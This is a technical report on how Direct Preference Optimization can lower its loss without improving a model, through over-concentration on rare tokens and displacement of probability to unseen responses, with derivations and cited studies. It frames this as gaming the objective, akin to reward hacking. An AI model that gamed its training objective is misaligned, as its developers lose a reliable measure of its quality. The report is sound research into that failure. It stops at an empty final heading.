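# Over-concentration of probability in Direct Preference Optimization, and how it games the log-ratio objective

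## What DPO optimises and what it means to game it

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model judged to be better. Training raises the log-ratio of the better response relative to that of the other. A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen copy saved before training began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs a second model to score responses and a compute-intensive loop of generating and scoring text.

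The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends only on the gap, so training can widen the gap while the model's own responses stay the same or get worse. The model may put far more probability on the preferred responses, or on a few words in them, than the comparisons justify. Or it may make both responses in a pair less likely, with the worse one falling faster and the lost probability going to text that nobody compared. A short derivation gives the loss, which helps explain how this can happen.

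### Probabilities, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

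The symbol π stands for the model being trained, called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 and its log-probability is −2.41 (all logarithms in this report are natural). Real responses are much longer, and 200 tokens at 0.5 each give a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so people usually work with logarithms. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others.

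Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually precedes DPO. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to minimise the average of −log π(y|x) over them, as *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the loss. This loss depends on the absolute probability of the target responses, and it falls exactly when their average log-probability rises.

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). In the original recipe, the fine-tuned model writes both responses and a human labeller picks one. These judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, because a labeller can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write a good one. But the label only ranks the two responses against each other, so both may be excellent or both poor.

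### From a reward to a loss

RLHF turns the comparisons into a reward function r(x, y), a score for each response, and then looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses to them. Here π_ref is the reference, usually the model as it stood after SFT, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it depends on which of them supplies the responses. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from the policy, so it grows when the policy often produces what the reference would rarely produce. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages the opposite difference over responses drawn from the reference, so it grows when the policy has made rare what the reference often produces.

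The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a learned reward is accurate only near the text it was fitted on, and that the policy may otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write it as the policy's average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Taking out a factor of −β leaves the average of

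log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The expression under π(y|x) would be a probability distribution if it added up to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), makes it one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is π*, which is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

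An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β is 0.1, which makes Z(x) equal to 2.793.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.0 | 0.179 | −1.027 | −0.103 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.1 | 0.292 | −0.027 | −0.003 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.529 | +0.973 | +0.097 |

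The last column is the reward column shifted down by 0.103, which is β log Z(x). That holds in general, because the formula for π* rearranges to

r(x, y) = β · [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The optimal policy and the reference policy therefore determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Response B is better than A, but the optimal policy gives it slightly less probability than the reference does, because C is better still. A labeller who saw only A and B would have preferred B, so a fall in the probability of a preferred response does not by itself prove that training has gone wrong.

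The constant would be a serious obstacle if anyone had to compute it, since Z(x) sums over every possible response. The Bradley–Terry model removes it. R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published this model of paired comparisons in 1952. It makes the probability that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

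Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. When the rearranged reward goes into this formula, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains contains only the policy and the reference. DPO puts the policy under training in the place of the unknown optimum and fits it by maximum likelihood, that is, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair,

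loss = −log σ( β × margin )

margin = [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

and training minimises the average over all pairs. Each bracket is the log-ratio of one response. Multiplied by β, it is the implicit reward: the score that the policy in effect assigns to that response, although nobody has trained a separate model to give scores.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that if the reference gives every response some probability, then for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so writing the reward this way excludes nothing that matters. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but it does not guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will find it.

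### The loss in numbers

The policy and the reference normally start as the same model, so at the first step both log-ratios and the margin are 0. The implied probability that the chosen response is preferred is therefore 0.5 for every pair, and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693.

Suppose that later in training a pair has reached a margin of 20, with β at 0.1, the default in the original paper. Then β × margin is 2, σ(2) is 0.881, and the loss is 0.127. A margin of 20 means that the odds of y_w against y_l have grown by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. If each response is 200 tokens long, this requires an average log-probability shift of only 0.05 per token, up in y_w and down in y_l. The margin is also 20 if the log-ratio of y_w is −5 and that of y_l is −25. In that case the preferred response has become about 148 times less likely than at the start of training, but the loss is still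 0.127.

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, to 0.018 at a margin of 40, but never reaches zero. With a larger β, a smaller margin gives the same loss. At β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a margin of 4 already brings the loss to 0.127.

Some developers average the log-ratios of a response's tokens instead of summing them, which changes the scale of β. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, averaged them to keep the training signal from favouring shorter or longer responses, and used β = 5. Averaging divides a response's log-ratio by its length, so for two responses of 5,000 tokens, a β of 5 has the same effect as a β of 0.001 with sums. Comparing β across papers without checking whether each one averages or sums leads to wrong conclusions about how close each group kept its model to the reference model.

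The DPO loss is derived from an objective with a KL constraint, but the loss itself contains no KL term and does not average over text that the policy generates. Even so, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the common description that the reference model builds the constraint into the loss implicitly.

### Where developers still use DPO

DPO spread quickly because it took little compute and its first results were good. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a DPO-trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 and OLMo among the large projects that relied on DPO.

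Much of the work of improving reasoning is now done with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and DPO has become one of several training stages, with its place in the order varying. Prignano and colleagues used it before reinforcement learning, straight after a long phase of training their one-billion-parameter mathematics model to imitate a stronger one. Their DPO stage had 140 updates of 128 pairs each. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese and English models, DPO follows SFT and runs for two epochs (passes through the data), over 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for a larger one.

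The Swiss AI Initiative applied DPO after reinforcement learning. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its 70-billion-parameter model was trained first with DPO on a fixed set of pairs and then with an online variant, in which the current policy writes new responses to each prompt and a judge model picks the best and the worst. The 8-billion-parameter model had only the online variant. When the developers tried the online variant on the larger model without first training it on fixed pairs, its responses were short and brittle. Over the whole preference stage, the average benchmark score rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the small model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the large one. DPO on fixed pairs cannot explain all of these substantial gains, because only the large model had it.

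DPO also has narrower uses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes experiments with about 50,000 preference samples in which a small amount of DPO reduced calls to tools that the model did not have and also raised reasoning accuracy. OpenAI offers DPO to customers through its API, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini on 438 pairs per epoch. The service doesn't show how OpenAI trains its own models, and most of what is known about current practice comes from developers of open models. Not all of them use DPO. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by a short run of reinforcement learning.

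### What gaming means

In RLHF, "reward hacking" fairly clearly means that the score from the learned reward model keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or drops. DPO has no separate reward model to hack, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, concede that the phenomenon is "not well-defined" for methods of this kind. Gaming the DPO objective can instead be defined as lowering the loss without improving the responses. The term implies no intent in the model. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and some of those adjustments do not improve quality.

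The definition needs a measure of quality from outside the loss. Researchers mostly use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed alternative. The loss and the win rate can diverge because the loss depends on the probabilities of texts already in the data set, whereas a user reads what the policy generates, which may not be in the data set.

In practice, a lower DPO loss does not reliably mean a better model. The 2023 paper reported a slight late decline in its dialogue win rates and raised over-optimisation as a possible cause. For the 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three related losses, including DPO. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the data set. As reverse KL from the reference grew, win rates rose and then fell.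 Runs with a small β moved furthest from the reference, and they often peaked after a quarter of one epoch, then declined. For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. In ordinary pre-training and instruction tuning, by contrast, a lower loss usually does go with a better model.

This is good evidence that gaming in the sense above occurs, but it comes from one task, one judge and models that are small by present standards, the smallest of which deteriorated soonest. A win rate also does not measure where the probability went, so it cannot distinguish over-concentration from displacement. In over-concentration, the policy puts more probability on a preferred response, or on a few of its tokens, than the comparisons justify. In displacement, preferred responses become less probable during training, but the loss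 still falls because rejected responses lose probability faster. The probability that both lose can go to responses that appear in no training pair for the prompt.

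## How rare tokens raise the log-ratio cheaply

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) writes it out as

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) ]

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. Each bracket is one token's log-ratio. DPO gives every bracket the same weight, so a gain of 2 on one token lowers the loss as much as a gain of 0.02 on each of a hundred. But tokens differ greatly in how much they can gain, and those with the most room are the ones to which the reference gives little probability.

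### The cap on a token's log-ratio

A probability cannot exceed 1, so log π(y_t|x, y_<t) is at most 0 and the token's log-ratio is at most −log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t). Training can therefore add at most 0.105 nats (natural-log units) at a token whose reference probability is 0.9, but up to 6.91 nats at one whose reference probability is 0.001.

Suppose a preferred response has ten tokens, nine with reference probability 0.9 and one with 0.001. Together, the nine common tokens can add at most 0.95 nats to the response's log-ratio, while the rare token can add 6.91, which is 88% of the maximum total of 7.86. With β at 0.1 and the rejected response's probability unchanged, making the rare token certain lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.406. Making the other nine certain as well lowers it only to 0.376.

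Any further reduction has to come from the rejected response, because a log-ratio has an upper limit but no lower one, as a probability can keep halving forever. For this pair to reach a margin of 20, the rejected response's log-ratio must fall by at least 12.14. Longer responses have higher caps. For 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the cap is 139 nats, so the cap on the total will rarely be a constraint, and the per-token caps mainly affect how the gain is divided among the tokens.

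Raising the log-ratio of a rare token also takes very little probability. Moving a token from 0.001 to 0.01 shifts 0.009 of the probability at that position and adds 2.30 nats to the log-ratio. Adding the same 0.009 to a token at 0.9 yields only 0.01 nats. A rare token also gains more from the same increase in its logit, the raw score that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raising one logit alone by 1 adds 0.998 nats for a token at 0.001, but only 0.065 for a token at 0.9.

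Gradient descent therefore acts more strongly on rare tokens. *GAW-PO* (2026) shows that for a token with current probability p, the absolute values of the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits add up to 2(1 − p). In the ten-token example, this sum is 0.2 for each common token and 1.998 for the rare one, so the rare token supplies slightly more than half of the total. The sum never exceeds 2, and a token at 0.001 is already so close to that limit that a token at one in ten million receives barely more. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the effect at the level of the logits when it describes a token's gradient as inversely proportional to its probability, which would let the one-in-ten-million token dominate all the others.

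Changes in the model's weights depend on more than the logits. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients in the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ten sampled sentences. Most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones, and less probable tokens tended to have larger gradients. They worked mainly with SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and averages over tokens, but found the same pattern for DPO.

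A rare token that easily raises the log-ratio may also be what made the response better. It can be the correct digit in a sum or a typing error, and the loss falls by the same amount either way. Yoon and colleagues tested how much unlikely tokens matter by training on all tokens, only on those with above-average probability in their response, or only on those below average. In all three runs the model learned to rank the training pairs. Training on the probable tokens alone did not improve the win rate, while training on the improbable ones alone beat training on everything. The improbable group contained about 40% of all tokens at the start, so it is far broader than the one-in-a-thousand token in the example. Still, the result counts against treating every large gain on an unlikely token as gaming.

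The first few tokens of a response offer the most room to raise the log-ratio. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) averaged log-probabilities by position over the test responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, and found them markedly lower for the first few tokens than for later ones. Changing these early tokens also changes everything the policy generates afterwards.

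Averaging over tokens, as Prignano and colleagues do, does not remove the imbalance. In the ten-token response, averaging lowers the cap from 7.86 to 0.786, but the rare token still accounts for 88% of it.

### Tokens that the preferred response does not contain

The DPO loss contains log-ratios only for tokens in the training responses, each at its own position, so its effect on rare tokens does not mean that it favours unusual words in general. Moving probability to any other token cannot raise the preferred response's log-ratio, and lowers it if the probability comes from one of the preferred response's own tokens.

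Suppose two responses are identical until one token, which is "red" in the preferred response and "blue" in the rejected one. The reference model gives "red" a probability of 0.3, "blue" 0.3 and "green" 0.4. Training then raises "green" to 0.78. If "red" and "blue" both drop to 0.11, their log-ratios are both −1.00 and this position adds nothing to the margin. If "red" drops to 0.20 and "blue" to 0.02, the log-ratios are −0.41 and −2.71, and the margin grows by 2.30. Since "green" gains the same amount in both cases, the margin grows in the second only because "blue" falls further than "red".

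"Out of distribution" can describe a token, a response or a prompt, and these are easy to confuse. A rare token in a preferred response is unlikely under the reference model, but it is in the training data, so its log-ratio is part of the loss. An unseen response appears in no training pair for its prompt, so the loss has no term for it, though it may consist entirely of common words. An unfamiliar prompt is unlike those in training, and the concern is whether anything the model learned will generalize to it.

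*Rethinking DPO* (2025) uses the phrase for unseen responses. It found that the combined probability of the two responses in a pair declined gradually under DPO, and inferred that unseen responses gained probability. But two long responses hold almost none of the total probability to begin with, so their loss alone could hardly raise anything else. Unseen responses gain noticeably only if many responses similar to the pair also lose probability, which the paper considers likely.

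Im and colleagues tested how well the implicit reward transfers to other data sets, whose prompts, responses and labellers may differ. They trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured how often the implicit reward, averaged over tokens, ranked held-out pairs correctly. It did so for 71% to 81% of UltraFeedback pairs, but for only 53% to 60% of pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data set of conversations. Guessing would give 50%. The implicit reward generalised poorly, but these results do not show that rare tokens or unseen responses gained probability.

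### A model simple enough to solve

The token arithmetic treats each position separately, whereas a model uses the same weights everywhere. Fisch and colleagues study what follows from such sharing in an extreme case, a bag-of-words model. It draws every token independently from one distribution, whatever the position and whatever came before. Each token i in the vocabulary has a single logit θ_i, and for a response of n tokens

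log π(y) = Σ_i c_i(y) · θ_i − n · log Σ_j exp(θ_j)

where c_i(y) counts how often token i occurs in y. If the two responses in a pair have the same length, the last term cancels from the margin. What remains depends on the surplus Δ_i = c_i(y_w) − c_i(y_l), the number of extra times that token i occurs in the preferred response. Each step of gradient descent on the DPO loss then adds a positive multiple of Δ to the logits. If all logits start at zero, they always equal s · Δ, with s growing throughout training.

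Proposition 2 in the paper concerns the probability of the preferred response, y_w. Since log Σ exp(θ_j) is at least as large as the largest logit, replacing it with that logit gives an upper bound on log π(y_w). As s grows, the first part of the bound rises by the sum of the surpluses of the n tokens in y_w, and the subtracted part rises by n times the largest surplus, so the bound can never rise. It stays level only if every token in y_w has the largest surplus, as with "b b" against "c c", and otherwise it falls at every step.

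Proposition 3 identifies a response that overtakes the preferred one. Take the token with the largest surplus and repeat it n times to form a response ŷ. Then

log π(y_w) − log π(ŷ) = s · k, with k = Σ_i c_i(y_w) · Δ_i − n · max Δ

and k is never positive. Unless every token in y_w has the largest surplus, the preferred response loses ground to the repetition at every step. Fisch and colleagues state the proposition for the difference between the two probabilities, but their proof establishes it for log-probabilities, as written here.

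A three-token vocabulary illustrates both results. Let the preferred response be "a b" and the rejected one "a c", with a uniform reference. Token a occurs once in each response, so its surplus is 0, while b has a surplus of +1 and c has −1. The logits of a, b and c are then 0, s and −s, and the margin is 2s.

| s | P("a b") | P("a c") | P("b b") | Log-ratio of "a b" | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
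| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 | +0.38 | 2 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 | −0.90 | 6 | 0.437 |

At first training seems to work, as "a b" becomes more likely and "a c" less likely. The probability of "a b", the preferred response, peaks at 0.165 when the margin is 1.67, and once the margin passes about 3.74 it is lower than it was before training. The loss falls throughout. By s = 3 the model produces "b b" nine times out of ten, although that response was in none of the preference pairs.

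The early rise is consistent with Proposition 2, which covers only the upper bound. Here the bound is e^(−s), which falls from 1 to 0.368 to 0.050 while the true probability rises and then falls. Fisch and colleagues write that DPO makes the probabilities of preferred outputs "catastrophically plummet" in this model. This is correct for the end of training, but the probability rises during the first steps.

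The response "a b" loses probability because b has the same logit in both positions. Raising b where the two responses differ also raises it in the first position, where it takes probability from a. If the logits 0, s and −s applied only to the token after an initial a, the probability of "a b" would rise to 0.317 at s = 3 and never fall. Language models condition on the preceding text but compute every prediction with the same weights, so they lie somewhere between these two cases. How close they are to the bag of words is an empirical question, which some researchers study using the similarity of embeddings, a model's internal representations of text.

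If the preferred response contains a rare token, its probability starts to fall later in training. If the reference instead gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.001 and 0.399, the probability of "a b" rises from 0.0006 to 0.25, a gain of about 6 nats, and starts to fall only at a margin of about 12.8. With β at 0.1, the loss at that margin is about 0.25, so a run could easily stop before the fall begins. At that peak, the probability of "b b" has also risen to 0.25, from one in a million, and b makes up half of all generated tokens, up from one in a thousand. You would not see this problem in the log-ratio of the preferred response.

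### How uneven the log-ratios are in real models

Few studies have measured how log-ratios vary across tokens in trained language models, and the most detailed figures are for tokens that became less likely. Im and colleagues compared three models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most token log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. For the other two models, they counted the tokens with log-ratios below −2.

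| Model | Tokens examined | Share below −2 | Average log-ratio of those tokens | Lowest log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58,655 | 4.9% | −4.09 | −22.6 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 55,261 | 1.8% | −5.90 | −57.4 |

Multiplying these averages by the token counts gives about 68% of the net change in log-probability in both models. These tokens account for a smaller share of the total movement, counting both rises and falls, because rises elsewhere offset some of the falls in the net figure. The count also leaves out large rises, so it doesn't show whether those are concentrated on a few tokens too. The extreme falls fit the asymmetry between ceiling and floor, because a rise of 57.4 would be possible only for a token with a reference probability of about 10⁻²⁵ or less.

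Many of the tokens that fell furthest look unimportant. Full stops, line breaks and "the" top the list for Mistral, and line breaks make up almost a fifth of the OLMo group. This is partly because such tokens are common in any text. A full stop can also be a rare token in the sense used here, if it appears where the reference model gives a high probability to the sentence continuing.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, averaged the log-ratios for each token in the vocabulary of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Only a small share of tokens changed much, and that share grew as β shrank. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the log-ratio fell most for the end-of-sequence token, which stops the response. The outputs therefore became longer, averaging 359 tokens at β = 0.01, compared with 205 before DPO.

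However, quality did not consistently rise or fall as the token changes became more uneven. The model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses, was 14.0 at β = 0.1. It rose to 16.3 at β = 0.01, where the token changes were more extreme, and dropped to 12.4 at β = 0.005.

Some large log-ratios are probably noise. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked individual tokens through DPO training and found that those with the largest log-ratios early on only partly overlapped with those at the end. Log-ratios also fluctuated more between checkpoints at positions where the reference model spread its probability over many tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This correlation was weaker for tokens with large log-ratios, so the reference model's uncertainty does not explain the biggest changes well.

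In contrast to these findings, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plotted the token rewards for a single pair of responses and described those from DPO as nearly uniform. One pair is weak evidence compared with more than 50,000 tokens per model, and a response can look nearly uniform even if one or two of its tokens are outliers. None of these studies tests the rare-token arithmetic directly, which would mean sorting the tokens of preferred responses by reference probability and reporting how much each group rose.

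## Why very different policies reach the same loss

The bag-of-words model was trained to prefer "a b" to "a c". It reached a loss of 0.437 with 90% of its probability on "b b", which was in none of the training comparisons. A policy that gave "a b" a probability of 0.9975 and "a c" 0.0025 would have exactly the same loss, because the odds of "a b" against "a c" are about 403 to 1 in both cases. The bag-of-words model cannot represent this better policy, but a model that conditions on earlier tokens can.

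The DPO loss has two separate defects. If one response wins every recorded comparison, no finite margin minimises the loss, so the margin can grow without limit. And at any given margin, the loss does not determine how probable the two responses are. Both defects are often called overfitting, but a change to the loss can stop the margin from growing without limit and still not determine the probabilities.

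### When one response always wins

Suppose that many labellers judge the same two responses and that a share q of them prefer y_w. The average DPO loss over their labels is

−q · log σ(z) − (1 − q) · log σ(−z), with z = β × margin

and its slope in z is σ(z) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(z) = q, which means a margin of log[q/(1 − q)] / β. With β at 0.1, this is 13.9 for q = 0.8 and 46.0 for q = 0.99. For q = 1 the slope is negative at every z, so a larger margin always gives a lower loss.

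*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that if y_w always beats y_l, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives y_l a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has less and less effect as preferences approach certainty.

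Real preferences are rarely certain, but small samples make them look certain. If labellers would choose y_w 80% of the time, three of them will all choose it with probability 0.51, and a single label always looks like full agreement. Fisch and colleagues expect preference data in many practical situations to have one label per pair, or a few at most, so training treats most pairs as if q were 1. A margin of 13.9 fits 80% agreement, but a pair with a single label still has a loss of 0.223 at that margin, so gradient descent keeps increasing it.

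A reward model fitted to the same labels would also need infinite rewards. In practice, developers regularise reward models, so these models underfit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this may make standard RLHF more robust. DPO skips the reward model, so it loses that regularisation.

They also ran DPO on a toy problem with three responses and one logit for each. The data had one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every strength of regularisation they tried. Three labels do not justify that certainty, so this is a clear case of over-concentration. It also isolates the effect of the runaway margin, because the comparisons connect all three responses and leave no doubt about where the probability should go.

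In a further experiment, DPO reportedly drives the probability of a response with no wins to zero. But the data set printed for this experiment has no comparisons involving that response, so its logit would have a gradient of zero. The claim makes sense for a response that has lost at least once.

Fisch and colleagues extend the argument to a whole data set in their Proposition 1. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Training can then change each margin without affecting the others. Each pair's term in the loss shrinks towards zero as its margin grows, so the total loss approaches its lower bound of zero only if every margin goes to infinity. No policy with finite parameters reaches that bound, so the "global minimisers" in the proposition are limits. The result holds for any positive β, which affects only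 how fast training moves towards the limit.

### The margin leaves the level open

Now suppose that the margin does have a sensible finite target. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, a paper whose method is also known as C2-DPO, study this case with soft labels, which count y_w as the winner with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. The loss is then lowest when

π(y_w|x) = η · π(y_l|x), with η = [(1 − ε)/ε]^(1/β) · π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)

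This is one equation with two unknown probabilities. If they are plotted against each other, the solutions form a line segment from the origin to the point where the probabilities add up to one. In their example, ε is 1/11, β is 1, and the reference probabilities are 0.02 for y_w and 0.01 for y_l, so η is 20.

| Policy | y_w | y_l | All other responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 |
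| Far end of the line | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Both more likely than before | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 2.30 |
| Both less likely than before | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.9958 | 2.30 |

The last three policies have the same loss, although one of them almost always produces y_w and another almost never does. Dividing both probabilities by a million would also leave the loss unchanged, because their ratio would still be 20. (The paper prints 0.001 instead of 0.004 in the last row, which gives a ratio of 5 and is not on the line.) These policies reach the lowest possible loss, which is 0.305 in this example because the labels are soft, though Asadi and colleagues describe them as solutions with zero loss.

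Rafailov and colleagues (2024) explain this with linear algebra, for any number of pairs. Each pair is a row of a matrix, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other possible response. Multiplying the matrix by the vector of all log-ratios gives the margins. Any change in the log-ratios that the matrix maps to zero is in its null space, and leaves every margin, and so the loss, unchanged. One such change adds the same amount to the log-ratios of both responses in a pair, if neither appears in any other pair. Another raises or lowers the log-ratio of a response that appears in no pair.

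The probabilities for each prompt must add up to one, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge, but this removes only one degree of freedom. If a prompt has K possible responses and m pairs with no response in common, K − 1 − m degrees of freedom remain. With three responses and one pair, for example, one remains. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ responses of exactly 20 tokens, so a few comparisons per prompt determine almost nothing about the whole distribution. To determine the policy completely, the comparisons would have to connect every possible response, as they did in the toy problem with a, b and c.

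Corollary 1 by Fisch and colleagues combines the two defects. It keeps the assumptions of Proposition 1 and adds that the reference gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if and only if it puts all its probability on responses that nobody rejected, with more than zero on each preferred response. The responses nobody rejected include every unseen one, so a policy that puts 99.9999% of its probability on unseen gibberish and divides the rest among the preferred responses is as optimal as one that produces only preferred responses.

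The assumption that pairs are disjoint is necessary here because a response that won one comparison and lost another would need a probability both above zero and equal to zero. The assumption fairly describes much preference data, in which few responses occur twice.

### What a finite target margin does

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues as an alternative to DPO, penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target of 1/(2τ), where τ corresponds to β. The loss rises again once the margin passes the target, so the margin no longer grows without limit. But fixing the margin at 5 or at 20 only sets the slope of the line in the example by Asadi and colleagues, and that line still extends to where both probabilities are almost zero.

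In the IPO paper, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum if the distribution that supplies the compared responses covers exactly the same responses as the reference and the policy. Without this condition, the loss can have infinitely many solutions. In an example from the appendix, the reference is uniform over three responses, but the comparisons involve only the first two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives the third.

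*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its analysis of IPO, that both the sampling distribution and the reference give every response a positive probability. A language model satisfies this in theory, because it gives every string of tokens some probability. However, the uniqueness theorem applies to the expected loss over every pair the distribution could produce, while a real data set is a finite sample that lacks almost every possible response.

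### Whether a reward model would rule these policies out

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that RLHF excludes some of the bad solutions that DPO permits. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that the policies reachable by fitting a reward model to the preferences and then optimising it with PPO are a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

The first half of the proof uses the link between rewards and policies from DPO's derivation. A policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so the two losses have the same minimum value. A policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model therefore also minimises the DPO loss, even if it exploits the reward model's mistakes.

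The second half of the argument requires a policy that DPO permits and PPO does not. The example has three responses and one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). When b is zero, the loss is zero for any split of the probability between y₁ and y₃ that leaves a above zero. PPO cannot arrive at probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for y₁, y₂ and y₃, because the optimal RLHF policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference probability of y₃ is zero.

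But the subset is proper only if the reference gives some response a probability of exactly zero, which a model that uses a softmax never does. Suppose the reference gives y₃ a probability of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each, with β at 0.1. The policy in the middle row is then the RLHF optimum for a reward that scores y₃ 0.61 higher than y₁ and scores y₂ extremely low. The data contain no comparison with y₃, so a reward model with these scores fits them as well as any other. In general, if the reference gives every response some probability, every policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, and the two sets of policies are the same.

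So the theorem does not show that RLHF is safer for language models. The case for RLHF depends on how each method treats responses outside the data. The DPO loss has no term for y₃. In RLHF, a reward model that happened to score y₃ the same as y₁ would leave y₃ with about 2% of the probability, and PPO would go wrong only if the reward model overrated y₃. Xu and colleagues point out that PPO also generates such responses during training, and the KL penalty then applies to them.

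### Chance wins and chance losses

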